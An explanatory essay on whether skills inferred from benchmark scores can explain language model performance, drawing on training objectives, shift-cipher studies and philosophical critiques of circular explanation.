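# Explaining language model performance by skills that are defined from results

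## Next-word prediction, test results and talk of skills

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers test the models on tasks such as arithmetic, translation and computer programming. When a model does well, they often explain the result by saying that it has a skill, such as deductive reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to.

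The longest part of a language model's training measures success by how well the model predicts the next word of a text, without reference to skills. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, developers do not train these models "with skills in mind". Researchers therefore have to identify skills some other way, usually by looking at which tasks a model completes. It is not obvious that a skill identified from these results can then explain them.

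### How next-word prediction works

Take the unfinished sentence "Fuel costs an arm and a", an example from the Quanta article. For every word in its vocabulary, the model calculates a probability that this word comes next. Perhaps "leg" gets 0.9 and thousands of other words share the remaining 0.1. The training program compares this with the word that the writer really used, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that makes the penalty smaller. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

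This task is next-word prediction, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. For a model $M$ and a text of $T$ words $w_1 \dots w_T$:

$$\text{loss}(M) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \log P_M(w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i)$$

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because writers do not all choose the same word. Suppose that after "Would you like some" half of all writers put "tea" and half put "coffee". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has made no error, but its loss is still log 2, or 0.69. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of the next word. A worse model that gives "tea" and "coffee" only 0.25 each, and spreads the rest over words that nobody would write, has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. The additional log 2 is excess entropy, the part of the loss that comes from the model's errors.

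In general, let $p(w)$ be the share of writers who would use the word $w$ at some point in a text, and $q(w)$ the probability that the model gives it. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)}}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)}}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{excess entropy}}$$

The last term, the excess entropy, is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the writers. The loss gives only the total of the terms. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that nobody can calculate the excess entropy from a collection of texts alone. A text records the one word its writer chose and not the others that would have done as well, so finding those other words requires asking people.

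### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Sometimes people leave no room for doubt. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the standard example in his doctoral thesis of 1972:

> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

Grammatically, "they" could mean either the councilmen or the demonstrators, but readers take it to mean the councilmen. In Winograd's companion sentence, which *Interpreting Winograd Schemas Via the SP Theory of Intelligence* (2018) gives as ending in "advocated revolution", "they" means the demonstrators. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the difference must come from what readers know about the world. Winograd attributed it to "our sophisticated knowledge of councilmen, demonstrators, and politics", in a passage that *Resolution of Difficult Pronouns Using the ROSS Method* (2014) reproduces.

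Arora and Goyal add the question "Who feared violence?" to the sentence so that it can be used as a measurement, with the two groups as possible answers. Readers are certain of the answer, so the entropy is log 1, or zero. A model that splits its probability 50–50 between the two groups has a loss of log 2, all of it excess entropy. The perfect model had the same loss on "tea" and "coffee", but there all of it was entropy. If a better model assigns the councilmen a probability of 0.9, its excess entropy falls to 0.11. According to Arora and Goyal, language models of around 2016 were still close to the 50–50 split on sentences like this one.

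Ordinary text does not come with such questions, so a wrong reading of "they" adds to the training loss only if it worsens the prediction of nearby words, for instance in a following sentence about what the frightened party did next. Arora and Goyal argue that ambiguous pronouns are common enough that a model that cannot resolve them will have excess entropy in many places, so lowering the loss tends to eliminate these errors. This is a plausible intuition, but in their theory they simply assume that a model's errors on well-chosen questions closely track its excess entropy.

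### Scaling laws, benchmarks and latent variables

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Arora and Goyal use the one for Chinchilla, a family of models from the company DeepMind:

$$L(N, D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.61 is the entropy of language, assuming that a model would learn the language perfectly if its size and data grew without limit. The other two terms together are the excess entropy. For a hundred billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, and for ten times as much of both it gives 1.74. The loss falls by only 7 per cent, but the excess entropy roughly halves, from 0.25 to 0.13, and Arora and Goyal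 hold that the excess is the part that matters for a model's mistakes. These numbers are for one model design and training method, though laws of the same general shape fit other models too.

The law predicts the loss, but to find out how a model does at school mathematics or programming, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Benchmarks let researchers compare models and repeat measurements, and their scores are the usual evidence for skills. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a high score on a set of mathematics problems counts as an ability to reason mathematically.

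A more careful researcher may treat the ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from patterns in observed data. Psychologists infer personality traits this way, from questionnaire answers that tend to go together. For language models, researchers use benchmark scores instead of questionnaire answers. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also tend to do well on four others, a researcher can posit a single quantity underlying all five scores and estimate how much of it each model has.

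### From a score to a skill to an explanation

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, groups the benchmarks for its newly pretrained models under headings such as "world knowledge" and "language understanding and reasoning". The second group includes WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style items with two options each. The largest new model gets 81.5 per cent of them right, against 78.9 for its predecessor. DeepSeek describes "a further, decisive leap in capability". But on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks in the same group, the two models are level, at 87.5 and 87.6. Whether reasoning has improved, and by how much, therefore depends on which items are used to measure it.

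Reasoning in this sense is a results-defined skill, meaning that a model's success on certain tasks or texts determines whether it has the skill, or how much of it. Few researchers state this definition explicitly, but Arora and Goyal do. They use a graph that links skills to the texts that require them, and they define a model's competence at a skill as its rate of success on questions about the linked texts.

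Suppose a model answers 92 out of 100 Winograd items correctly, and someone writes that it has the skill of resolving ambiguous pronouns. This is harmless as a summary of the score, and it usually implies a useful prediction that the model would do about as well on another hundred items of the same kind. But writers often go on to say that the model scored 92 *because* it can resolve ambiguous pronouns. This treats the name for the score as its cause, and if there is no other evidence of the skill, the explanation looks circular.

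The history of Winograd's example shows how much can depend on the first of these steps. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), simply matching word features or counting which words occur together was not supposed to be enough to pass. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports Levesque's claim that a system with human-level results would have the commonsense knowledge that people use for the task. Statistical language models then succeeded at the test. Their scores could mean that they had acquired this knowledge or that the test did not require it.

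Developers also explain one skill by another. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document on testing and safety that accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that any skill at cyber tasks "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The claim about targeted training is definite, because Anthropic can check it against its records of what it trained the model on. It is harder to see what the "general capabilities" add to the explanation unless they can be identified independently of the model's performance on other tests.

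### What happens after pretraining

People sometimes object that a language model does "only next-word prediction". This describes the first stage of training, pretraining, though not always exactly. DeepSeek, for example, adds a second, smaller penalty for errors in predicting one token further ahead. Developers now continue training well beyond this stage. The six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) are a useful example because the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published its data, code and methods. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining then kept the same objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including longer documents and records of software agents (models that act through tools such as a search engine) at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings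 and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models in general now have a midtraining stage.

The objective changes in post-training, where the team uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

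If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each successful attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. If all eight get the same reward, the program discards the group.

Skills might enter training through the rewards. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model before merging them, using rewards that are more mundane than the versions' skill-like names suggest.

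| Version | What the grader scores |
|---|---|
| Search | Whether the submitted answer matches the known answer |
| Tool use | The final state of a database, plus checks by another language model |
| Knowledge work | The finished files, judged against the criteria of the task |
| Reasoning | The answer, judged by fixed rules or by another language model |
| Instruction following | The share of requirements met; for factual questions, whether the model answers correctly or rightly declines |

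Other developers' documents from 2026 are consistent with this where they describe the rewards. DeepSeek uses fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a model that grades against written criteria for the rest. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every reinforcement learning task has a correctness check that a program can run. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning", but does not specify what earns a reward. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise introduces post-training by its aim, an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. Going by the published rewards, a "reasoning" version of a model is one that developers have rewarded for right answers to problems they classify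 as reasoning.

"Outcome" is a slightly loose word for what these graders score. The K2 Team also subtracts points from some versions when the model sends a malformed request to a tool, invents a tool or repeats a request, so the score depends on how the model made the attempt as well as how the attempt ended. A developer could also write a criterion for whether an argument is sound, but the grader would still be scoring a piece of output.

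During training, the knowledge-work version's reward rose from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent with penalties counted, but only from 69.3 to 80.3 without them. The K2 Team concludes that about half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties. The team also asked whether training had given the model new abilities or had concentrated "abilities the model already has" into its first attempt. The chance of success on a single attempt rose from 73.3 to 89.3 per cent, while the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rose only from 90.7 to 98.1. The team infers that most of the gain was concentration. This is informative, but the ability that the model "already has" is again a skill defined from results, here as at least one success in 32 attempts.

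In 2026 the word "skill" has a second technical meaning: an Agent Skill is a reusable set of instructions for a software agent. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, describes the required file, SKILL.md, which gives the model domain knowledge without retraining. The file exists regardless of the model's scores, so researchers can run the same tasks with and without it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which made this kind of comparison on 87 tasks, the average pass rate was 33.9 per cent without the files and 50.5 per cent with them. Skills in the older sense, such as pronoun resolution and deductive reasoning, can't be tested this way because they aren't separate files that researchers can remove.

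## What the training objective explains without skills

Researchers can avoid a circular explanation by using a model's training task, instead of skills, to explain its results. They know this task before they run any test, so they don't have to infer it from the scores.

Biologists often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, and it does better in tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Embers of Autoregression* to introduce what they call the teleological approach of identifying the problem a system developed to solve and predicting the system's strengths and weaknesses from it. For a pretrained language model, that problem is predicting the next word in internet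 text.

### Classification as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives a mathematical argument of this kind for text classification, where the task is to choose the right label for a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

Their starting point is that people can often rewrite such a task as sentence completion. Add the words "This movie is" to the end of a review, and "good" becomes a likelier next word if the review was positive. (Without the added words, most of the probability would go to words that begin a new sentence, such as "The".) A classifier can use more words than one. It gives each word $w$ a weight $v(w)$, positive for "good" and negative for "boring", and computes a score for the text $s$ from the probabilities of the next word:

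$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_w v(w)\, p^*(w \mid s)$$

Here $p^*$ stands for the true probabilities in human writing. The sign of the score gives the label. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a classifier like this solves it well. More exactly, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, gives an average classification loss of at most $\tau$.

A real model has only approximate probabilities. Suppose that its loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, so that its average excess entropy is at most $\epsilon$. The theorem then states that a classifier using the model's probabilities achieves

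$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how well the training text covers the task. If reviews of this kind make up a thousandth of the training text, $\gamma$ is 0.001.

The proof has three steps. Let $d(s)$ be the change in a text's score when the model's probabilities replace the true ones. First, the classification loss rises by at most the square root of the average of $d(s)^2$ over the task's texts. Second, that average is at most $1/\gamma$ times the average over all the training text, because in the worst case every error falls on the task's texts. Third, Pinsker's inequality limits $d(s)^2$ to $2B^2$ times the excess entropy at $s$. Together, these steps give the bound. Its last term contains a square root, so a model must cut its excess entropy to a quarter to halve that term.

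This argument does not involve skills. The classifier succeeds because the label affects what people would write next, which the model has roughly learned to predict. The theorem also suggests why prompts help. Adding "This movie is" moves probability onto words that indicate the label, so the classifier can use smaller weights, which lowers $B$.

The bound is a weak guarantee for real models, though. The theorem covers the hinge loss, a common penalty. A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless, and the formula can give a bound below 1 only if $\epsilon$ is below $\gamma/2$. For texts that make up a thousandth of the training data, the excess entropy would have to be below 0.0005, far less than the 0.13 that the Chinchilla formula gives even for a very large model. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is pessimistic,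 and they prove a stronger version for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

They also checked whether real tasks are natural, using a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On sentences from film reviews, a classifier that saw the probabilities of 30 or fewer relevant words was right 82.6 per cent of the time, or 85.4 per cent with a prompt. When the classifier instead saw 768 random combinations of the probabilities of all words, it was right only 67.5 per cent of the time. This supports the sentence-completion idea, but nobody has the true probabilities, so the evidence that a task is natural came from a model's success at it. Asking people to complete the sentences would be a more independent check.

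The argument covers classification but not writing a program or a proof, and it does not consider the model's design or training algorithm. A classifier that used GPT-2's internal features, the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, reached 87.5 per cent on the same reviews without a prompt. The theory explains why the features should be useful, but Saunshi and colleagues do not claim to explain why the features do better than the quantities in the theorems.

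### Probable answers to tasks with one right answer

McCoy and colleagues looked for an effect of the training objective in decoding shift ciphers, where probability should be irrelevant. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode it, the reader counts back the same number of places, which gives the same answer whether the original sentence was ordinary or bizarre.

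They nevertheless predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every sentence except the correct one, and the second factor would make no difference. But neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the correct decoding is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and that, based on the letters alone, the model favours "owl" over "own" by ten to one. If "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" in that position, the product favours "own" by a hundred to one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote "own".

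The main experiment used 100 sentences from a news site. A second set replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and a third shuffled the words of the second. The models were given all the sentences with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet, and were asked to decode them. GPT-2's probability estimates for the encoded sentences were about the same across the sets. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

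Models were also expected to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. In C4, a large collection of internet text, the most common shifts in letter-shift ciphers are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. When the encoded text consisted of ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent correctly with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and at least 50 per cent with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3 per cent correctly with each of the remaining shifts, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

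These results are hard to explain by a skill. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's scores for shifts of 1 and 3 might have said that it could decode shift ciphers, and would then have expected it to manage a shift of 2. The explanation from the training objective predicted the results better. It is also not circular, because McCoy and colleagues counted the shifts in C4 and estimated the probability of the sentences without using GPT-4's scores.

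Sorting provided a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32 per cent in reverse. For numbers, texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

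One result did not fit the explanation, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. This is reasonable, but the explanation would become very hard to refute if researchers could attribute every mismatch to training text they had not seen.

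McCoy and colleagues themselves state a more basic limit of the approach. They claim only that some things are harder for a language model than others, not that models are incapable of the harder ones. They also deliberately used simple prompts, although step-by-step prompts can raise scores considerably. The objective therefore explains why GPT-4 did better with a shift of 1 than with a shift of 2, but not why it reached 82 per cent or could decode a cipher at all.

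Researchers have also used simple statistics to describe how models change during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' behaviour with the frequencies of short word sequences, called n-grams, and with the similarity in meaning between words. During pretraining, all the tested models overfitted to longer and longer n-grams, whatever their size, design or training data. This describes the models' behaviour fairly thoroughly without referring to skills, but it covers general tendencies rather than success at particular tasks.

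### Models trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the earlier study with OpenAI's o1, which was released in preview in September 2024. The model was a natural next test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, rising from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

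Task rarity had little effect on o1's scores on the original tasks. GPT-4 had scored only 3 per cent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, but o1 scored 99.9 per cent, against 100 for first letters. The effect returned when McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. For instance, when asked to sort words that all began with "i", o1 did better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also wrote far more tokens to form second-letter acronyms than first-letter ones, so the rarer task still took more work even though the scores were almost equal.

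McCoy and colleagues see this as what one would expect from a model with both kinds of training. In their view, reinforcement learning improved the scores, while next-word prediction influenced the pattern of errors. They may be right, but this explanation is looser than the one for GPT-4, because they can attribute the effect's persistence to pretraining but could also have attributed its disappearance to reinforcement learning. A stricter test would require a prediction of how much of the effect should remain after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

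Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, later used shift ciphers to compare ways of writing prompts, testing single seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 per cent and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4 per cent. Single words are easier to decode than sentences, but these scores suggest that uncommon shifts had become much less of an obstacle. The test used only high-probability words, so it can't show whether improbable answers were still harder. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its score fell to 24.6 per cent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

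An error in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) resembles the ones from 2023. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It got the meaningless second word right and turned the first into an English word, as one would expect from the theory, though this is only one example. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures a related preference more cleanly. Its prompts are random strings of letters, and the possible answers are the shifts. No shift is a better answer than any other, so a consistent preference for some of them must come from the model.

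The OpenAI models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not conclusive evidence of how strongly the probability of an answer affects models from late 2026.

### Equal loss and different abilities

The training objective works well for explaining tendencies that run through all of a model's output. It is much less useful for establishing which skills a model has, because the loss is an average. Suppose two models each answer one question about each of 1,000 texts, and 100 of the texts require working out what a pronoun refers to. If each model fails on 50 texts and every failure counts equally, the two models have the same average error, whichever texts they fail on.

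| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 100 pronoun texts | 5 | 50 |
| Failures on the other 900 texts | 45 | 0 |
| Total failures | 50 | 50 |
| Competence at pronoun resolution | 95% | 50% |

Competence here means the rate of success on the texts linked to a skill, as Arora and Goyal define it. Each question has two possible answers, and model B does no better on pronouns than random guessing. Its average error is the same as model A's.

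This is the worst case that $\gamma$ allows for in Saunshi and colleagues' theorem. The pronoun texts are a tenth of the total, so the failure rate on them can be up to ten times the average of 5 per cent. If a task accounts for a thousandth of the training text, its error could be a thousand times the average. Arora and Goyal add assumptions about how skills are distributed over texts, which limit how much errors can concentrate on one skill ("Skills as groups of texts" explains how).

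Somebody also had to pick out the 100 pronoun texts, because nothing in next-word prediction identifies them. One could equally sort the 1,000 texts by subject, length or the writer's age and calculate a competence for each group. The loss would be the same however the texts were grouped, so it can't determine which groups correspond to skills.

A model with no excess entropy makes no prediction errors on any group of texts, so the problem might disappear as models improve. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined models with almost no excess entropy. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, so that they could calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in a missing word. They then tested whether simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal representations could identify grammatical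 categories at certain places in a sentence. One model had ordinary training, while another of the same design and size had an additional objective intended to spoil its usefulness for other tasks without changing its loss. They also evaluated a hypothetical "look-up table", a model whose representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities.

| | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
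|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither learning the right probabilities nor Saunshi and colleagues' notion of a natural task can fully explain the success of language models.

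Liu and colleagues base their explanation on the training algorithm. Because each training step uses a random sample of text, the parameters keep moving slightly even after the loss has stopped falling. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that this movement tends towards "flatter" solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, among models with equal loss, flatter ones did better on other tasks. This explanation doesn't involve skills, but it depends on the training algorithm as well as the objective.

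The experiment differs from the pronoun case because the differences that Liu and colleagues measured show up when someone builds a classifier on a model's representations or trains the model further. Two models that gave the same probabilities after every possible text would respond to every prompt in the same way, however different they were inside. The models in the experiment were also small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues note that getting this close to the minimum loss on real text was not computationally feasible. For ordinary language models, Arora and Goyal say only that two with the same cross-entropy can differ "somewhat" on language tasks. The pronoun case shows that models of equal loss can differ greatly, but the evidence here does not establish how often real models differ that much.

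### "Only trained to predict words"

Training a model only to predict words does not mean that it has no skills, as some people argue, because the same objective can be met in different ways. Arora and Goyal mention a related position, the "stochastic parrots" view, which holds that everything a model has learned to do was already present somewhere in its training text. That is a claim about the data rather than an argument from the objective.

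Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a language whose only words are an opening and a closing bracket, and whose sentences contain equal numbers of each. The training task is to guess a hidden bracket. One solution is to count the visible brackets. If there is one more closing bracket than opening brackets, the hidden one must be an opening bracket. Another solution is to combine many random features so that the right answer comes out for every sentence, which amounts to memorising the answers. Both solutions have a loss of zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution, which uses the counting features, very probably transfers, after a little further training, to the task of counting surplus brackets in strings that need not balance. They give no such guarantee for the memorising solution.

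So if we know only that a model was trained to guess brackets and guesses them perfectly, we cannot conclude either that it counts or that it does not. To find out, researchers would have to test it on something new or look inside it, as they do when they search for circuits ("Skills as units learned during training").

The cipher experiments don't support the argument either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes them as analysis at the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and leaves open how it solves it. McCoy and colleagues say that a model may behave as Bayes' rule suggests without doing any such calculation. They do recommend thinking of a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system" and not as a solver of mathematical problems, but this need not mean that the model lacks mathematical skill. In their own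 example of the nutcracker, the need to find buried seeds explains why the bird has a good spatial memory.

The premise is also out of date for current models, which undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but describes the scientific interpretation of such models as unsettled. As with training that rewards the right words, a developer who knows that training rewarded correct solutions does not yet know how the model arrives at them.

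## When a skill explanation is circular

Suppose a researcher tests a language model on 40 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. So all whales breathe air." The model has to say whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and it gets 36 right. The researcher reports that the model has a deductive skill of 0.9, and adds that it did well on the test because of this skill.

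A critic could object to this explanation as follows:

1. The researcher ascribes the skill to the model because of its results.
2. Nothing except the results determines what the skill is.
3. The researcher then names the skill as the cause of the same results.
4. So the explanation adds nothing to the results.

Objections of this kind are much older than language models. The most famous version comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which doctors examine a candidate for a medical degree. When they ask why opium makes people sleep, he answers that it contains a sleep-inducing power. He also says that rhubarb and senna purge bile because they contain a purgative power. The chorus applauds both answers. He could explain the effect of any drug this way without knowing anything about it except the effect.

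In the twentieth century the behaviourist B. F. Skinner made the same complaint about psychology and called inner causes of this kind explanatory fictions. In his view, saying that a person plays the piano well because of musical ability only describes the same facts twice.

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, extends the complaint to psychological laws, which psychologists often call effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaking mouth tend to hear the consonant that the mouth appears to make. Saying that someone heard the wrong consonant because of the McGurk effect does not explain the error, since the effect is just the name for people hearing consonants in this way. Cummins concludes that effects need explaining and do not explain anything. He takes the same view of the Law of Effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat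 actions that bring a reward. It restates in general terms that a pigeon pecks a key more often if it gets food for pecking. Behaviourists relied on this law, so Skinner's complaint also applies to his own school.

### Which premises hold

Researchers usually ascribe skills because of results, and there is nothing wrong with inferring a cause from its effect. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they explained the irregularities by Neptune's gravity. This was not circular, because "planet" had a meaning that did not depend on Uranus. The astronomers knew what to look for and where to point a telescope, and they found Neptune in 1846.

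The objection therefore depends mostly on the claim that the results alone determine what the skill is. Sometimes this is true by definition. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring observed that people's scores hardly change when they repeat an intelligence test, and that different tests rank the same people in roughly the same order. He then wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, to be used only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as his final view.

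Boring's article also shows how easily such a definition turns into a circular explanation. Some people had complained that the tests were unfair to those who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. But he had defined intelligence by the tests, and the tests had time limits. Slow workers therefore had less intelligence by definition, and no observation could have counted against his reply.

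The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that ordinary measurement is different, because people have learned to isolate length and weight whether they are measuring soldiers, bricks or molecules. Someone who doubts a pair of scales can weigh the same brick in another way, but on Boring's starting definition, an intelligence test can be checked only against other intelligence tests.

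Deduction is less open to the charge of circularity than intelligence is, because it can be defined without reference to any model's results. Logicians say that a conclusion follows if it cannot be false when the premises are true. This definition determines the right answer to each of the 40 syllogisms, and to any others a researcher might write. It specifies the task and what counts as success, but not what goes on inside a model that succeeds, so the critic can still object if "deductive skill" means nothing more than success at the task.

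For other skills, researchers lack even a clear definition of the task. Cummins observes that multiplication is easy to specify because each pair of numbers has one product. Intelligent chess is harder to specify because good players may choose different moves in the same position. He thinks the only way in practice to specify a function for playing chess is to write a program that computes it. "Reasoning" and "language understanding" are more like chess than multiplication, so the critic has a stronger case that explanations citing them are circular.

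The critic also assumes that the researcher uses the skill to explain the same results that revealed it. Tønnessen (2011), in *What are skills?*, explains why this would be a mistake. If researchers define intelligence as the score on a certain test, they cannot also say that intelligence caused the score. But a researcher might measure deductive skill with syllogisms and then use it to explain why a model makes few mistakes in legal arguments. This explanation could be false, but it is not circular, because the researcher did not use the legal arguments to measure the skill.

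### Four different faults

People use the word "circular" for several mistakes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The critic's argument is circular because it defines the skill by the results the skill is supposed to explain. If "deductive skill" means success on these 40 syllogisms, then "the model succeeded because it has deductive skill" means that it succeeded because it succeeded. More data would not help, since defining the skill as success on 4,000 syllogisms would be just as circular. The researcher needs a different definition, for instance one that also covers arguments the model has not seen.

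Even with good definitions, a researcher can go wrong by using the same data to propose a skill and to confirm it. If a model guesses its answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, sorted by topic into 100 groups of ten, it will get eight or more right in about five of the groups by luck alone. The researcher could then credit it with five skills, such as answering questions about birds, and cite the same scores as evidence. Testing the model on held-out data would correct this error, because it would get only about five of ten new questions about birds right.

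Held-out questions are less useful for checking whether a skill's name is accurate. Researchers tend to name a skill after the tasks that revealed it, and the name suggests that the model does those tasks in the way it describes. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), gives the example of BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did well on benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from others. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that three rules of thumb could largely explain its scores. One was to accept any conclusion that had enough words in common with the premises. New questions of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the rules would have worked on them too. The researchers had to write examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer,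 and BERT did worse on these.

A different fault is to add skills after the fact so that no failure ever counts against the explanation. For example, a researcher could explain GPT-4's uneven results on shift ciphers by saying that it had a skill for shifts of 1 but lacked one for shifts of 2. If GPT-4 then failed on long sentences with a shift of 1, the researcher could add a skill for short sentences. These skills would fit the results perfectly because the researcher had invented them to fit. Researchers can legitimately replace a broad skill with a narrower one, but the narrower skill then has to pass a new test.

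### A second test with invented words

So far, "deductive skill 0.9" only restates the score of 36 out of 40. The researcher could test whether it means more by using it to predict the model's score on 40 new syllogisms made of invented words, such as "All sprells are dorfs. All dorfs are mips. So all sprells are mips." The logic is the same as in the argument about whales, so a model with a deductive skill of 0.9 should again get about 36 right.

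The original score already makes luck very unlikely, since a model that guessed would get 36 or more right about once in 11 million tests. But there are at least two other explanations. The questions and answers may have been in the model's training text. Or the model may have judged whether each conclusion was true, without considering whether it followed. Whales do breathe air, for example. If most of the valid arguments in the test had true conclusions and most of the invalid ones had false conclusions, a model could do well without using the premises.

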